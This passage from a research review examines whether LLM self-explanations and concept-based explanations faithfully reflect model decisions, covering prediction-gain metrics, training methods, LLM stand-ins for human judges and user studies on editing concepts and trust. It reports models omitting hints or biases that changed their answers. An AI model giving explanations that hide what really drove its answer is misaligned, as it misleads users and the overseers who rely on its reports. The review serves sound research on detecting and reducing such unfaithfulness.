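| Qwen3.5-9B | With a hint | 0.274 | −0.083 |
| Gemma 4 12B | With a hint | 0.335 | −0.190 |

Both measures give poor scores on the questions with hints, where the models usually didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer. On social bias, the two measures give conflicting results and even rank the three models in opposite orders, but the intervals are too wide to draw firm conclusions from the rankings.

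The disagreement is possible because prediction gain measures only what an explanation adds to a predictor's own guess. Suppose a model predicts that a reviewer won't return and cites the high prices, which did decide the answer. The explanation gets full credit under the correlation. But a predictor would probably have guessed without it that lower prices would change the answer, so the explanation adds nothing. It also leaves out how much lower the prices would have to be, which the predictor may need to know for a closer case.

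An explanation can also help predict a model's answers while omitting a concept that influenced them. The nursing explanations might help a predictor with candidates of different ages or skills, and omitting gender would hurt its predictions only on questions that changed the candidates' genders. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions. Matton and colleagues chose questions intended to expose hidden bias, while most of the datasets in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are ordinary prediction tasks. The gain it reports was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 0.06, and highest on diabetes, at 0.43.

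Prediction gain also depends on whether the predictor uses the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had LLMs predict the outputs of separate text classifiers. They balanced the test so that half of the classifier's answers were wrong. Always giving the correct label would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, LLMs that had seen only the task and the label names matched it more than 70% of the time, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation, as Mayne and colleagues do, accounts for this high baseline, but a gain near zero may still mean that the predictor ignored a good explanation.

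*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports an intermediate result from a test that needs neither rewrites nor a predictor. GPT-5-mini and three other models chose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni then fitted a weighted sum of the differences between the options for each model, which correctly predicted 80% of its choices on new problems. The attribute a model named as most important made the largest contribution to its sum only 61% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. Some of the mismatches may arise because the weighted sum only approximates how the models choose.

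*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a way to know in advance how much weight a model should report giving each attribute. It trains the model to make choices according to random preferences, then asks it about those weights in a separate conversation. Because the preferences are random, common sense can't supply the answer, the way it may have for the explanations borrowed from other models.

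*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may also change the decision, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. In *Walk the Talk?* the models reasoned in writing as part of their response, so the text could influence the answer, while in *NeuroFaith* they answered first and explained afterwards. Scores from the two designs therefore measure different behaviour.

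### Training for faithful explanations

It is hard to train a model to explain itself faithfully because nobody can write the correct explanation in advance. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed approximate ones. For each text x they blanked out one word w at a time and computed

influence of w = p(predicted label | x) − p(predicted label | x without w)

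They then trained two Tulu 2 models, built on the older Llama 2, to give the most influential word as their explanation. They trained other versions to blank out that word, or to replace it so that the prediction would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit changed the model's prediction. The table gives the share of the larger model's explanations that were faithful when it predicted the sentiment of tweets.

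| Type of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the most important word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change a word to alter the prediction | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the correct sentiment labels instead did not help, so the improvement came from the explanations. The percentages are low partly because the test is strict. Removing one word often leaves enough evidence for the same label, and even the constructed explanations that named a word passed only 30.4% of the time.

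A model trained to name important words also got better at blanking them out and at rewriting the text. Naming important words improved on other tasks too, by 7.2 percentage points when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points when it was to classify news by topic. Blanking out and rewriting did not transfer reliably to new tasks. When Doi and colleagues allowed explanations of several words and compared those of equal length, only naming words improved consistently. These results concern individual words, so they don't show that a model can learn to report its use of a broader concept such as sarcasm.

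In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a random word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. For random words, the correlation between the insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The improvement also held on datasets left out of training.

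Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was much weaker. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on user opinions. Training on opinions did not show a similar effect, and neither did Qwen. The scores for opinions are hard to interpret because the paper gives the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for this method and for another that only taught the models to detect influence. Cheah and colleagues also labelled the insertions only once, before training, according to which ones mattered, and did not update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels.

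*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports a much larger improvement in a narrower setting, where the explanations help predict which requests a model will refuse. Training the explanations raised the prediction gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Also training the behaviour to match the explanations gave a smaller gain of 0.66 but made the model safer.

The answer can also be made to fit the explanation without any training. Luo and colleagues have a second LLM delete every concept that the explanation didn't cite, then ask the model the shortened question. In the nursing example, the model would have to choose without knowing the candidates' genders. On questions with hints, this raised the correlation between concepts' effects and their mentions from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. On social bias, it raised Gemma 4's correlation from 0.62 to 0.82 but left Qwen3.5-9B's almost unchanged, at 0.79. Qwen3.5-9B cited different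 concepts each time it answered the same question, so each run deleted different information and created new hidden influences. Deleting uncited concepts also doesn't correct explanations that cite concepts with no effect.

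## Can people use the concepts to predict or correct the model?

Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations by having an LLM use them to predict a model's other answers. Researchers also use this kind of test on concept-based explanations. It measures simulatability, or how well someone who has seen an explanation predicts the model's outputs compared with someone who hasn't. Predictions are scored against the model's outputs, even when those are wrong. If the model classifies reviews, for example, a person who labels every review correctly will mispredict the model's output on the reviews it gets wrong.

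### LLMs as stand-ins for people

Comparing many explanation methods this way would take thousands of human guesses, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, had LLMs do the guessing. They explained versions of DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3 8B that classified biographies by occupation, tweets by emotion and two collections of film reviews by sentiment. In its full form, the test has three phases:

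1. The stand-in reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter most for each label.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without any explanations.

The third phase leaves out explanations because they could give away the answer. The classifier also gets half of the 40 texts wrong, so a stand-in can't do well just by knowing the correct labels.

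The table compares five ways of finding concepts in a classifier's activations, plus single neurons, with GPT-4o-mini as the stand-in. The win rate is how often a method beat having no explanation, with ties counting as half. The last column gives the average difference in accuracy.

| Source of the concepts | Win rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 65% | +7.6 |
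| Sparse autoencoder | 57% | +3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | 57% | +3.5 |
| Single neurons | 53% | +2.1 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 47% | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% | −2.8 |

NMF represents each activation as a sum of concepts that cannot cancel each other out. It requires activations with no negative numbers, so the researchers had to retrain two of the classifiers. PCA reproduced nearly all of a classifier's predictions in the HI-Concept experiments, but here it made the stand-in slightly worse on average. Results varied a lot, and on one of the film review collections NMF was the only method that did better than giving no explanation.

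The researchers also found that presenting a concept as the five words that activate it most worked better than giving it a name from a list that OpenAI's o1 had written in advance.

### How reliable are the stand-ins?

The main evidence that LLMs can stand in for people is that different LLMs rank the methods similarly. On the biographies and tweets, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ranked NMF first and put PCA and singular value decomposition below the other methods. But this agreement doesn't show that people would rank the methods the same way, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of it.

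Some evaluations use LLMs as stand-ins for people, relying on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), in which LLMs reproduced most of the conclusions of a user study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this was only one study in one field, and that it didn't test whether LLMs can rank several explanation methods. Evidence from outside this field suggests that LLM stand-ins find too many effects. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 earlier studies, but depending on the model, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. An evaluation with LLMs could therefore easily show a difference between explanation methods that people would find equally useful.

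The stand-ins also made no use of the explanations when they could do the task without them. When GPT-4o-mini had the label names and examples, explanations made practically no difference to its accuracy. They helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", and then they raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points with examples and 15 without. Much of the 15-point gain probably comes from working out what the labels mean. Someone who reads that "surgery" and "scalpel" count towards Class_0 can guess that it means surgeons, without learning anything about how the classifier makes mistakes. In their 2026 study of the same problem, Poché and colleagues also found that LLMs often bypass the explanations.

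### When people do the guessing

Sun and colleagues ran a simulatability test with 24 people, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news items. The participants first judged each text without help, then used an explanation to predict the classifier's output. ECO-Concept's explanations raised the share of correct guesses from 81% to 98% for beer and from 71% to 87% for news.

However, participants could see an explanation while they guessed that showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between labels, so they could read the answer from it. The third phase of ConSim prevents this. The result shows that people can follow the explanations, but not that they learned to predict the classifier on new texts.

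The study is also weak evidence that ECO-Concept explains better than other methods. Cockatiel, an older method, scored 97% on beer and 83% on news. Each score comes from 60 guesses, three per text, so the two methods differ by one guess on beer and two on news. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.52 to 4.45 on beer and from 4.44 to 4.55 on news, although Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase trust.

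### Correcting a concept value

When a user corrects a concept value, the score from a linear head changes by the concept's weight times the size of the correction. The restaurant model from the beginning has weights of 2.0 for food and 1.5 for service and a bias of −0.2. If a review praises the service but a joke about waiting leads the encoder to assign it −0.8 for service, along with +0.2 for food, the score is −1.0 and the model calls the review negative. Correcting the service value to +0.8 raises the score by 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, to 1.4, and the prediction becomes positive.

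A correct edit can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Suppose the same reviewer hated the food, so the food score should have been −0.9, and the review really is negative. The encoder's mistakes on food and service had roughly cancelled out. Correcting only the service score gives a total of 1.4 and the wrong label, while correcting both gives −0.8 and the right one. Leakage can cause the same kind of harm, as in the "mentions food" example. An edit to a concept with a small weight may not change the prediction.

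The benefit of correcting concepts therefore depends on which ones people check. *Measuring What Matters* measures this benefit as the gain in accuracy from a limited number of corrections per case. Knab and colleagues describe methods that pick out the concepts most in need of checking, carry a correction over to related concepts, or reapply it to similar cases. They note that these methods have rarely been tested with real users.

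Most experiments simulate the user with information that a real user wouldn't have. *Caption Bottleneck Models*, for example, describes images in words and then adds the top concept of the correct class to the description, but a user who already knew the correct class would not need the classifier. Adding the concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong.

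### What people do with editable concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two user studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's label, some also saw six concepts marked as present or absent, and some could also edit those concepts. The table shows how often they were right.

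| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, the three kinds of help did not differ significantly overall, but concepts helped people avoid the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, 68% of those who saw the concepts were right, compared with 55% of those who saw only the label.

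People changed wrong concept values more often than correct ones, but they left most of the wrong ones alone. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on birds. Editing was associated with better judgement only on birds, where people were right 88% of the time when they had edited something and 79% when they hadn't. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. About a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone, but the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated.

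Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing works best when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to check. A striped chest, for example, is easier to check than "time pressure" in an email. The two studies differ in both respects, and one uses text while the other uses images, so they can't show which difference mattered.

The figures for emails probably also overstate the value of human judgement. The model was right about 92% of the emails in its full test set, but the researchers included a higher share of mistakes so that participants would encounter some. Based on the published figures, people who saw the concepts were right about 87% of the time when the model was right. If they behaved the same way at the model's usual error rate, they would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 92% if they accepted every label. This estimate is rough because the researchers also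 chose difficult emails.

People edit a model's concepts for other reasons besides fixing mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts divided their edits almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting concepts in other ways. Lay people made more edits when the model was inaccurate. The paper interprets much of the editing as an attempt to understand the model, but warns that editing for this purpose may be impractical for many users.

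### Removing "overpriced" from a review classifier

A user can also remove a concept from every prediction by setting its weights in the head to zero. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* demonstrates this by removing "overpriced" from CB-LLM's classifier of Yelp reviews, on the grounds that people in different places have different ideas of what is expensive. One reviewer loved the lobster tails but complained about the bill. Without "overpriced", concepts such as "amazing flavors" dominated, and the prediction for this review changed from negative to positive.

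Removing the concept for complaints about price turned the verdict positive for 2,726 reviews in the test set. The developers then used a separate language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, to check whether these reviews complained about the price. It found the complaint in 2,162 of them (79%). Removing "unappetizing food" instead turned 370 verdicts positive, and the checker found that complaint in 313 of those reviews (85%).

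The changed verdicts show that the head used the variable, and the 79% is some evidence that the variable has to do with price. But the paper doesn't report how often the checker would find the same complaint in other negative reviews. If that share were also close to 79%, the result would not link the variable to "overpriced" in particular. A useful comparison would be to remove another negative concept with a similar influence and count the price complaints in the reviews whose verdicts then change.

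In the remaining 564 reviews, either the checker missed the complaint or the variable was responding to something else. The second explanation is plausible because CB-LLM's correction step may have led the variable to encode part of the overall verdict. The check also covers only reviews whose verdict changed, so it doesn't measure how many price complaints still count against a business. Some probably do, since the classifier has other concepts about money, such as "excessive fees".

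The check also doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. CB-LLM with the correction step correctly classified 98.1% of the 38,000 reviews in the standard Yelp test set, so it made fewer than 750 mistakes. If the developers edited that version, at least 1,900 of the 2,726 changes replaced a verdict that matched the reviewer's rating with one that didn't. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to ignore price, but they would need new labels, such as people's judgements of the food and service alone, to tell whether the edited classifier does what they want.

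### How many concepts can people take in?

CB-LLM's Yelp classifier has 248 concepts, too many for anyone to check for each review. The best-known study of this limit, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), used images. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people photographs of places such as kitchens and art galleries. Participants marked which concepts on a list were present, and a program used their marks to score each of four classes. Participants then guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

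| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Predictions matching the model | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

In the third column, the prediction for people in the concept groups is the class that scored highest based on their own marks. People took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions were no better. Even 8 concepts gave only a small advantage over example images.

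The study recommends using fewer than 32 concepts partly because of what people said they wanted. When they could trade simplicity against the share of predictions that an explanation got right, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The limit is therefore not a point at which understanding drops sharply. Marking every concept is also more work than reading a short list of the important ones.

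Evidence on text is more limited. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. When Sun and colleagues gave ECO-Concept more than 20 concepts, a smaller share of them had a clear and distinct meaning, but they measured this automatically and did not test readers.

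ConSim allowed up to 500 concepts but showed the stand-in only those with at least 5% of the total importance for some label. This keeps the list short, but it leaves out small contributions that can together decide a close case.

### More trust without better judgement

An explanation may increase people's trust in a model without helping them spot its mistakes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding LLM-written text to visual explanations raised people's average trust rating from 3.76 to 4.01 and made them feel they understood the system better. Both results are self-reported, so they don't show whether people got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The 2025 review also reports that explanations using rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

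*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) directly compared people's trust in a language model's answers with the quality of those answers, which were based on retrieved documents. The two did not always match. Citing sources raised trust most, but only for factual or technical questions, and some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the subject.

Letting people correct a model can make them think less of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that giving feedback could lower people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, perhaps because it made mistakes more noticeable. Bogani and colleagues found a hint of the same effect: overall trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of help, but people who had edited concepts agreed less that the model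 could outperform a novice. On birds, the same people made the best use of the model.
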